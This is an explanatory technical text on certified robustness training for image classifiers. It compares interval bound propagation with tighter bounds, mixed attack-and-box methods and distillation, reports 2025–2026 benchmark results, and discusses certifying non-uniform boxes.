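The next table shows the effect on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The figures are averages over five runs, with errors verified by IBP alone.

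| Version | Error on unaltered images | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| Normalisation in every layer | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| Normalisation and initialisation | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Normalisation and penalties | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| All three | 51.7% | 65.6% |

Most of the gain comes from batch normalisation. Without the penalties, the new initialisation makes the result slightly worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation reduces the spread of the outputs, which may hinder the first stage of training, when ε is still small. They found it more useful in deeper networks, where the boxes grow more.

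Their best run had a verified error of 65.03%, compared with 68.44% for Gowal and colleagues' network when checked with IBP alone. They estimate that training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the 3,200-epoch schedule would have taken about 45 processor-hours on similar hardware. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all state-of-the-art methods in 2026 still use these penalties.

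### What training does to the weights

IBP is exact for a linear network when all the paths from an input to an output contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to this using local tightness, τ, which counts only the paths through units that are on. They also tested plain IBP and two methods that combine IBP with attacks, IBP-R and SABR, on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, where training with PGD or COLT had given a τ of 0.057 or below.

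The last column below is calculated from τ. If we add up the absolute values of all the path contributions to an output, those with the minority sign make up (1 − τ)/2 of the total, and they cancel against the rest.

| Training | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | τ | Share with minority sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 48% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 41% |
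| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 10% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 | 44% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 | 2.5% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 | 1.2% |

After PGD training, positive and negative paths cancelled almost completely. After IBP training at 8/255, nearly all paths had the same sign, and the IBP box was only about 2% wider than the smallest possible box. Local tightness may slightly overstate how tight the IBP box is. It was about 1.2% too high when Mao and colleagues checked it against exact values for an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network.

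A network can also avoid cancellation by having fewer paths. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero. Other kinds of robust training also produced sparse filters.

How far τ rises depends on the size of the box used in training. Mao and colleagues trained three-layer networks at values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP, τ increased with ε until it reached 0.98, while with PGD it hardly changed.

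They also proved a version of this for linear networks. The part of the loss that comes from the box is the worst-case loss minus the clean loss. To a first approximation, a small training step that reduces this part cannot lower τ. The proof assumes that τ is the same for every input and output, and that a change in the weights has a much larger relative effect on IBP's bounds than on the true ranges. The toy network is an extreme case of the second assumption, since its IBP bound tightens as a decreases while its true minimum margin stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover training on the clean loss, which may lower τ.

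### Why width helps more than depth

Because a larger network should be able to fit the training images better, Mao and colleagues varied the depth and width of networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP certified. Adding layers raised this share only up to seven layers. Beyond that, the share fell and τ rose, a sign that training was restricting the weights more strongly. Widening a seven-layer network, up to 16 times its normal width, kept raising the share by smaller and smaller amounts, while τ slowly declined.

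This is partly because, at random initialisation, τ falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width. Training therefore has less cancellation to remove from a wide network than from a deep one.

Narrow layers can also loosen the boxes. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a network can compress them through a narrow layer without losing anything important. The box can still grow, however, and in Mao and colleagues' linear compression example it grows 64-fold. If the middle layer is as wide as the input, it can copy every coordinate, and the box doesn't grow at all.

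The effect of extra width on certified accuracy on test images ranges from large to negligible. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, while τ fell from 0.87 to 0.80. In the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, doubling the width raised certified accuracy at 2/255 only from 55.9% to 56.2%. At 8/255, certified accuracy after IBP training fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that extra width helped in every setting.

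### The cost in clean accuracy

Tight boxes restrict what a network can compute. For example, suppose the toy network must also classify a second image, the point (0, 2), which belongs to the rival class. Its margin, as defined in the table, should then be negative. With a = 1, that margin is −1, and the network classifies both points correctly up to a true radius of 1/2. Setting a = 0 made the boxes exact, but the network then ignores x2 and gets (0, 2) wrong.

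IBP can certify both points at the same ε only if a satisfies two conditions:

- for (0, 0), a must be below 1/(2ε) − 1
- for (0, 2), a must be above (1 + ε)/(2 − ε)

At ε = 0.3, certifying both points would require a to be below 0.667 and above 0.765, which is impossible, so training can preserve only one of the two certificates. The largest radius at which IBP can certify both points is 2/7 (about 0.286), reached at a = 0.75, which is only slightly larger than the original 1/4.

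The same conflict arises in real networks with thousands of images. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the four-layer network was 18 percentage points less accurate after IBP training than after PGD training at 2/255, and 27 points less accurate at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues still describe certified networks as far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones.

After IBP training, loose bounds explain only a small part of the remaining errors. In *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with Shi and colleagues' method at 2/255 classified 61.5% of the images correctly, and 51.8% correctly under attack. A verifier proved it robust on 49.5%, so better verification could raise that last figure by at most 2.3 points.

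Whether the restriction improves certified accuracy depends on ε. In the three-layer networks, pushing τ higher reduced both certified and clean accuracy when ε was 0.005 or less. When ε was 0.01 or more, it raised certified accuracy, because the gain in provability outweighed the loss in correct answers. The four-layer networks followed the same pattern. At ε = 2/255, COLT's published certified accuracy was 60.7%, well above the 51.3% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP was ahead, with 31.0% against COLT's 26.7%.

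### When is IBP training sure to work?

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that IBP training can reach a point where IBP certifies every training example. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes and one hidden layer of m ReLUs. Training changes only the first layer, which starts with normally distributed random weights.
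- Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and ε is fixed from the start.
- No two training inputs are multiples of each other, even after any permitted changes.
- ε is small enough and m is large enough.

The loss then falls exponentially with a probability as close to 1 as we like, but a higher probability requires a smaller ε and a wider network.

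The proof relies on individual weights barely moving in a very wide network. Few ReLUs switch on or off, so the loss keeps falling at a steady rate. This argument holds only for a limited training time, which grows in proportion to √m. But the boxes are loose at the start, and for large m the initial worst-case loss grows in proportion to ε√m. The time needed to remove that loss therefore also grows in proportion to √m, so if ε is too large, widening the network never allows enough training time.

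For n training inputs with d coordinates each, the derivation requires ε to be below a quantity proportional to 1/(d^2.5·n⁴), though the theorem as printed has n³ instead of n⁴. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels, d^2.5·n⁴ is about 2 × 10²³, so the guarantee covers only radii far too small to be useful.

Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 5, keeping ε fixed throughout. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far above zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger values, the error ended close to 50%, no better than guessing. These results agree with the theorem but don't show that training must fail at these values of ε, since the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. Gowal and colleagues' best network for all ten digits had a certified accuracy of 85% even at ε = 0.4. It had more layers, and they raised ε gradually during training. The theorem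 covers neither of these differences.

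## Why does training on loose bounds beat training on tight ones, and what works best now?

IBP training tightens the boxes but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Training on linear bounds usually produces worse networks than IBP training does, even though linear bounds are tighter to begin with and so might be expected to restrict the weights less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional architecture on MNIST with five kinds of bounds at ε = 0.3, then certified each network with the bounds used to train it.

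| Bounds | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for one network trained in the ordinary way, so a higher score means tighter bounds. hBox keeps exact linear expressions through affine layers and stable ReLUs but replaces the output of an unstable ReLU with an interval. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP by 0.7 points on one of six combinations of dataset and network, and no method did better than IBP on the other five.

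hBox is never looser than IBP, so with the weights for which IBP certifies the most images, hBox certifies at least as many. Weights at least this good therefore exist for hBox, but training with hBox fails to find them.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Training adjusts the weights by following the slope of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter bounds make this slope a poor guide, because the loss can jump or bend sharply when the weights change slightly.

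Their example of a jump is the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 if w is at most 0, and of slope 1 if w is positive. Its lower bound on the output is 1 up to w = 0, then drops to just above 0 and equals w from there. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following the slope means increasing w, which restores the bound to 1 only at w = 1. Lowering w by 0.1 would also restore it, but the slope at 0.1 doesn't reflect the jump at 0.

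hBox has jumps where a ReLU becomes stable. Consider ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs are on for every x, the two terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. IBP and DeepZ bounds have no such jumps.

DeepZ has a different problem, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction, the sensitivity is the highest power of δ that can appear in the output bounds. IBP only adds bounds, multiplies them by fixed weights and applies ReLUs, so its output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The lines in DeepZ and CROWN have slopes of the form u/(u − l), and later layers combine many such fractions, which can produce high powers of δ. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the sensitivity is 1 for IBP and hBox,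 up to 20,100 for CROWN-IBP, and up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. These are worst-case limits, but a function with high powers can have many dips where training gets stuck.

Their most direct test of jumps was to damage IBP on purpose. Before each ReLU they widened the interval, either by a fixed amount of 1 at each end or by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumps as the bounds move:

| Jumps per unit of movement | Certified accuracy on MNIST |
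|---|---|
| none (always widened by 1) | 80.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% |
| 100 | 79.9% |
| 300 | 79.0% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% |

The versions with jumps are tighter than the version without, so looseness can't explain the collapse in the last row. But the jumps did serious harm only when there were a great many of them, and with only a few, the tighter bounds still did better. The experiment doesn't show that CROWN has enough jumps to explain its results.

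The comparison of the five bounds is weaker evidence. IBP is the only one that has neither jumps nor high sensitivity, so any other property unique to IBP would fit the ranking equally well. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the other bounds, for example by giving CROWN a fixed lower line. Removing one defect often made another worse, and no repaired version beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

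If jumps and dips in the loss are the obstacle, removing them should let tight bounds beat loose ones. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at given weights with its average over random nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that this average has no jumps, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local dips less sharp.

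In the one-weight example with w = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the slope of CROWN's bound is 1, but the slope of the averaged bound is about −1.6, so training on the averaged bound would lower w towards the better value. For a small convolutional network, the effect depended on σ: a bad dip in the loss remained at 0.000001 and disappeared at 0.00005, but at 0.0005 the loss was almost completely flat.

Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses. It needs no slopes, but 256 trial networks per step cover only 128 directions. RGS averages the slopes at two randomly shifted sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but an average of slopes can miss a jump. In the one-weight example, the average slope is 0.84, which still points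 the wrong way.

The table shows certified accuracy for a small convolutional network. MN-BaB, a complete verifier, checked every network, so the results don't depend on matching the verifier to the training bounds.

| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | IBP with PGPE | DeepPoly with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
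| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, partly because PGPE lowers IBP's own results by three to four points. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, whose IBP bounds are extremely loose, and this may have put IBP at a disadvantage. In a fairer comparison, between DeepPoly trained with PGPE and IBP trained the ordinary way, DeepPoly is ahead by 0.3 and 1.3 points at the two smaller values of ε and behind by about 3 and 3.5 points at the two larger ones.

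Tight bounds can beat IBP even with ordinary training when ε is small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a deeper network called CNN5, IBP training reached 45.4% and DeepPoly training reached 53.2% without any smoothing. RGS raised DeepPoly's figure to 54.9%, so most of the gain over IBP did not come from smoothing. Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large values of ε, 0.3 and 8/255. Difficult optimisation is probably part of the reason looser bounds can train better, but at large ε IBP's strong restriction on the weights may also help.

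DeepPoly is still too computationally demanding for CNN7, the seven-layer network with about 17 million weights that researchers normally use for comparisons. The best network that Balauca and colleagues trained with RGS had 1.25 million weights and reached 59.3% certified accuracy at 2/255.

CROWN-IBP training is a compromise that takes less computation. As ε rises during training, the method gradually shifts from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound, and a weight β sets the share of CROWN-IBP. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned this method on CIFAR-10, the best results at ε = 2/255 came from keeping a larger share of the tighter CROWN-IBP bound to the end of training, while at 8/255 that share had to fall almost to zero. The smoothing experiments showed the same dependence on ε.

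### Mixing attacks with boxes

The most successful methods keep IBP but reduce its influence. Attacks can underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP can overestimate it, so a mixture of the two can be closer to the true value than either alone. Training on the mixture also restricts the weights less than training on IBP alone.

SABR computes the IBP loss over a small box around an attack point. PGD first looks for a bad input. The method then moves that point inwards just far enough for a box of radius λε to fit inside the permitted region, where λ is between 0 and 1, and runs IBP on the small box:

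SABR loss = IBP loss over the box of radius λε around the moved attack point

MTL-IBP uses the whole region for the IBP term and takes a weighted average of two losses:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss

A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead and then computes the loss once from the result.

TAPS divides the network into two parts. It uses IBP to enclose the output of the first part in a box, then runs PGD inside that box to find values that give the second part a high loss:

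TAPS loss = loss of the second part at the worst point PGD finds in the hidden box

The box includes hidden values that no permitted input produces, so using it overstates the loss. PGD may miss the worst values in the box, which understates the loss and partly offsets the first error. A variant called STAPS starts from a small input box, as SABR does.

IBP-R, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the boxes only for a penalty:

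IBP-R loss = attack loss over a larger region + ρ × total area of the ReLU triangles

The larger region has a radius of at least 1.6ε, so that the network learns to be robust with a margin. For an unstable ReLU with input in [l, u], the triangle relaxation has an area of −lu/2. Shrinking these triangles makes a later proof easier, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty on their area. The method omits the penalty for an image if the attack has found an error, since there would be nothing to prove. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP-R trained in less than a third of COLT's time.

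Apart from IBP-R, these methods can move gradually between adversarial training and IBP training, and the best setting depends strongly on ε. In De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the settings for CIFAR-10 were:

| Setting | At 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| λ in SABR | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| α in MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 0.5 |

Even an α of 0.004 can give the IBP loss a lot of weight, because that loss can be enormous. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, plotted IBP losses of roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.4% of that is roughly 400 to 4,000. Losses this large can also make training unstable. When an 18-layer network was trained with MTL-IBP at 8/255, IBP could certify almost no images. It could certify nearly 20% with a version of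 MTL-IBP that multiplies powers of the two losses instead of adding them.

### The loss is not a bound, but the certificate is

The ordinary IBP loss is never below the true worst-case loss, but mixing in an attack removes this guarantee. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, the lowest margin is 0.2, so the true worst-case loss is 0.60. The IBP lower bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04.

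PGD finds the true minimum if it reaches (0.4, 0). But if it starts at (−0.2, 0), both hidden units are off, so the loss has no slope and PGD doesn't move. The table shows the training losses in both cases, with λ = 0.25 for SABR and α = 0.1 for MTL-IBP.

| Training loss | Attack reaches (0.4, 0) | Attack stays at (−0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| SABR | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.64 | 0.39 |
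| IBP alone | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the last column, SABR and MTL-IBP both give losses well below the true 0.60. A low training loss therefore proves nothing about robustness.

The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier computes them after training, from the finished weights and over the whole box of radius ε.

These networks need a stronger verifier, though. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published versions of several methods for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. CROWN certified 53.2% of the images for IBP training, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. The original publications had reported 63.2% for MTL-IBP and 62.8% for SABR with complete verifiers, which use branch and bound. The mixed methods are therefore better only for someone who can run the longer verification. At 8/255 the choice of training method matters less, since CROWN certified between 32.3%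 and 34.5% for all three.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, for certification with the help of another, the teacher, which is adversarially trained and so accurate but hard to certify. De Palma's method, CC-DIST, compares the two networks just before their last layer. It shrinks the student's IBP interval for each value there towards the value at the attack point, then adds a penalty for the squared distance between the teacher's value and the farther end of the shrunken interval. The rest of the loss is the same as in CC-IBP.

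At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one teacher classified 88.2% of the unaltered images correctly and its student 81.6%. The verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Over six runs, adding distillation to CC-IBP raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

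AD-CERT, the method proposed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares the class probabilities instead:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher + α × IBP loss

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image with the student's for the attacked image. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margins grow, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for them. If the teacher gives "airplane" a probability of 80% and "bird" 10%, the best margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1.

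Using the attacked image is essential. When a student learned only to match its teacher on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under attack was more than 41 points below the teacher's.

### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

The next table lists results for ReLU networks and for SortNet, which has a specialised architecture. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that retrained and tuned the main methods with shared code. The rows marked "retuned" come from Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, and each shows one of several settings they found. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pictures.

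| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8% | 64.4% | MN-BaB |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9% | 64.5% | α,β-CROWN |
| | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | α,β-CROWN |
| | CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | α,β-CROWN |
| | SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | Lipschitz bound |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, CTBench | 54.3% | 35.4% | MN-BaB |
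| | IBP, retuned | 51.0% | 35.4% | α,β-CROWN |
| | CC-DIST | 55.1% | 35.5% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | α,β-CROWN |
| | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | Lipschitz bound |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, CTBench | 36.0% | 27.7% | MN-BaB |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% | α,β-CROWN |
| | SABR, retuned | 42.1% | 27.4% | α,β-CROWN |
| | CC-DIST | 43.8% | 27.9% | OVAL |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | α,β-CROWN |
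| | SortNet | 25.7% | 18.2% | Lipschitz bound |

At 2/255, Kaulen measured 66.0% for a standard CIFAR-10 network before the 2026 verification competition, higher than any score in the table.

SortNet clearly leads at 8/255. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, which here means that changing every input by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. A margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so any larger margin certifies the prediction without a search. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. In the other two settings, SortNet is well behind the mixed methods.

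Scores are much lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, CC-DIST reached 28.2% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy, while the 2018 IBP network reached 6.1% certified accuracy.

### What better tuning does to the rankings

Each method in the table has many settings, such as the learning rate, the ε used in training and how fast it rises. Most publications report one choice of settings for their own method and compare it with older scores. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. They ran 300 trials per method and dataset, scored them with incomplete verification, which takes little compute, and used α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks.

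The search often improved on published results, including those of the oldest methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning raised the clean accuracy of Shi and colleagues' version of IBP from 66.8% to 71.4% and its certified accuracy from 52.9% to 55.5%. Much of IBP's improvement came from giving the clean loss more weight, and for longer, than later work had.

Poor tuning of competing methods had exaggerated some differences. In CTBench, MTL-IBP had 27.7% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 21.0% for SABR. After retuning, the best comparable figures were 30.7% for MTL-IBP and 28.9% for SABR, and SABR had higher clean accuracy. The better method on Tiny ImageNet therefore depends on how much certified accuracy someone would give up for clean accuracy.

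At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) contribute to the combined front. Well-tuned plain IBP certifies about as many images at this radius as methods published five years later. At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better. In the published comparison, retuned IBP certifies at best 56.0% of images, more than eight points below retuned MTL-IBP. So the claim that progress has been overstated holds mainly for larger radii.

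Uneven tuning can also affect comparisons between the newest methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that AD-CERT certifies 5.4 points more than CC-DIST on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when both use the same settings. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST certified only 59.8% with them, compared with 64.6% in De Palma's own experiments. AD-CERT's lead over that higher figure is about half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy, although more tuning might also improve AD-CERT.

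Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a percentage point as noise, because results varied by about that much when they repeated training with different random seeds. By that standard, the ranking of the leading ReLU methods on CIFAR-10 is mostly undecided. Publications also use different verifiers and time limits.

Even the absolute scores are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their figures comparable. When they instead chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method's front was worse in both clean and certified accuracy.

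## Must the certified region be a cube?

All the certified accuracies so far come from tests at a single radius, such as 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to the same amount, so the permitted inputs form a cube. A single radius is easy to state and compare, but the feature that affects the answer most limits how much all the others may change.

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 4 − 4·x1 − x2 and the input is (0, 0). If x1 can change by up to r1 and x2 by up to r2, the lowest margin is 4 − 4·r1 − r2. When r1 and r2 are equal, the lowest margin reaches zero when both are 0.8. When r1 is only 0.5, r2 can grow to 2 before the lowest margin reaches zero.

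Equal allowances make even less sense when the features have different units, such as an applicant's income and number of late payments. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) adapted a linear-programming verifier to use a separate allowance for each feature and obtained larger certification margins than with a uniform allowance. IBP needs no new rules for this because the input radii it starts with can be unequal.

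### A half-width for each feature

Let r1 and r2 be the half-widths of a box centred on the toy network's input (0, 0). The sum h1 + h2 equals the largest of 0, x1 + |x2| and 2·x1. If r2 is at least r1, the sum is at most r1 + r2, so the box is safe when r1 + r2 < 1. If r2 is smaller than r1, the box is safe when r1 < 1/2.

A safe box is maximal if enlarging any of its intervals would add an input that changes the answer. The half-widths (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9) all give maximal centred boxes, as do infinitely many others. At these exact sizes the two classes tie at a corner, so a certified box must be slightly smaller.

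IBP bounds each hidden unit by r1 + r2 and their sum by 2(r1 + r2), so it certifies only boxes with r1 + r2 < 1/2. This limit is half the true one when r2 is at least r1. IBP is exact when r2 = 0, because x2 causes all the looseness in this network.

IBP certifies each of these boxes, so the network is safe on their union. This union is the diamond |x1| + |x2| < 1/2, which has area 1/2. The largest cube that IBP certifies has area 1/4.

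### Which safe box is the largest?

With so many maximal boxes, choosing one requires a measure of size. Three candidates are the volume, the sum of the widths and the smallest half-width. For the linear classifier, each of them favours a different box:

| Measure to maximise | r1 | r2 | r1 × r2 | r1 + r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest half-width | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Volume | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
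| Sum of widths | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The volume is largest when both features use the same share of the margin. The sum of the half-widths is largest when the feature with the smallest weight uses the whole margin. No centred box can beat the best cube on smallest half-width, because a box whose smallest half-width is 0.8 contains the cube with half-width 0.8.

A box doesn't have to be centred on the input, either. In the toy network, lowering x1 never raises a hidden unit's value, so a safe box can extend without limit towards negative x1. A centred cube can't represent such a box, but IBP can certify it because the upper bounds on h1 and h2 don't depend on the lower end of x1.

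The volume of such a box is infinite. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) met the same problem with a classifier that ignores changes in some directions, and measured only the part of the region inside the cube of possible inputs. If we likewise restrict the toy network's inputs to values between −1 and 1, we can compare four safe boxes:

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Distance from (0, 0) to nearest side | Shortest edge | Area |
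|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1/2, 1/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| [−1, 1/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| [−1, 1/3] | [−2/3, 2/3] | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The cube in the top row is not maximal, since its x1 interval can extend to −1. The box in the bottom row has the largest area possible here, but the input lies on its edge, so the box doesn't cover even the smallest increase in x1 and gives no guarantee at any perturbation radius. A large volume is weak evidence of robustness unless the box also leaves room in the directions an attacker could use.

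### Optimising the half-widths

Bisection works for a single radius, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784 half-widths to set. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, adjusted them all at once by following the slope of the certified bound. Their method maximises

log r1 + log r2 + … + log rn

on the condition that the lower bound on every margin stays above a small positive number. Maximising this sum also maximises the volume, and it keeps every half-width above zero.

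The method computes bounds with parallel lines, as in DeepZ, and intersects them with interval bounds at every layer. It can then calculate how the margin bounds change with each half-width, just as training calculates how a loss changes with each weight. The optimiser only penalises violations of the condition, so its result may violate it slightly. A last step repeatedly multiplies all the half-widths by 0.99 until the condition holds, so the certificate is valid even if the optimisation stopped too early.

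For the toy network, using IBP bounds alone, this optimisation would return the cube with half-width 1/4, because IBP gives x1 and x2 the same weight. Separate half-widths increase the volume only when the bounds weight the features differently.

The next table shows part of Liu and colleagues' results for networks with three hidden layers. To compare a box with a cube, they took the geometric mean of the box's half-widths, which is the half-width of a cube with the same volume. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

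| Dataset | Training | Half-width of certified cube | Geometric mean of separate half-widths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (300 units per layer) | ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| | PGD | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| | PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| | PGD | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Comparing raw volumes would make even the small gains look enormous, because in 784 dimensions a ratio of 1.13 multiplies the volume by more than 10^41.

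The gains are larger after adversarial training. For a linear classifier, the ratio equals the arithmetic mean of the weights' absolute values divided by their geometric mean, so it is high when the network relies on some features much more than others. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that adversarially trained networks use fewer features. For one digit image, some pixels had half-widths of up to 0.4, although the attacks in training changed each pixel by at most 0.1. But the bounds are loose, so the proportions of these boxes depend on the bounding method as well as the network.

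In a network trained adversarially to tell 1 from 7, the half-widths were small around the horizontal stroke that only the 7 has, while those in the ordinary network showed no clear pattern. Boxes for different images had similar proportions. In the digit networks with 300 units per layer, the average cosine similarity between two images' lists of half-widths was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after adversarial training, where 1 means identical proportions. Random lists of numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The half-widths for one image could therefore be a good starting point for the next.

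### Growing a box with a verifier

A complete verifier can certify larger boxes, but it returns only yes or no, so it provides no gradient for enlarging the box. The simplest method is to start at the input and use bisection to find how far one side of the box can move outwards before the verifier finds a counterexample, then repeat this for every other side. One pass makes the box maximal, because a side that couldn't move further when the box was smaller still can't after the box has grown. For a CIFAR-10 image with 256 possible values per number, the box has 6,144 sides and each takes up to eight verifier calls, for a total of up to about 49,000.

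The result depends on the order in which we extend the inputs. If we extend x1 first in the toy network, with inputs between −1 and 1, we get [−1, 1/2] × [−1/2, 1/2]. If we extend x2 first, we get [−1, 0] × [−1, 1].

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, move all the sides together. Their system, MaRVeL, uses a mixed-integer solver that also returns the weakest points, the inputs in the box where the margin is smallest. MaRVeL uses the slope of the margin at those points to find which sides can move outwards without reducing the margin much. If the enlarged box turns out to be unsafe, MaRVeL returns to the last safe one and limits the sides that moved too far.

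In the toy network, the weakest points of a small square around (0, 0) lie on its right-hand edge, where the margin is 1 − 2·x1. Any widening of the range of x2 lowers the smallest margin, even though the margin's slope in x2 is zero between the corners of that edge. After widening, the weakest points are the two right-hand corners, where an increase in |x2| lowers the margin as much as an equal increase in x1. The left-hand edge never affects the smallest margin, so it can move all the way to −1.

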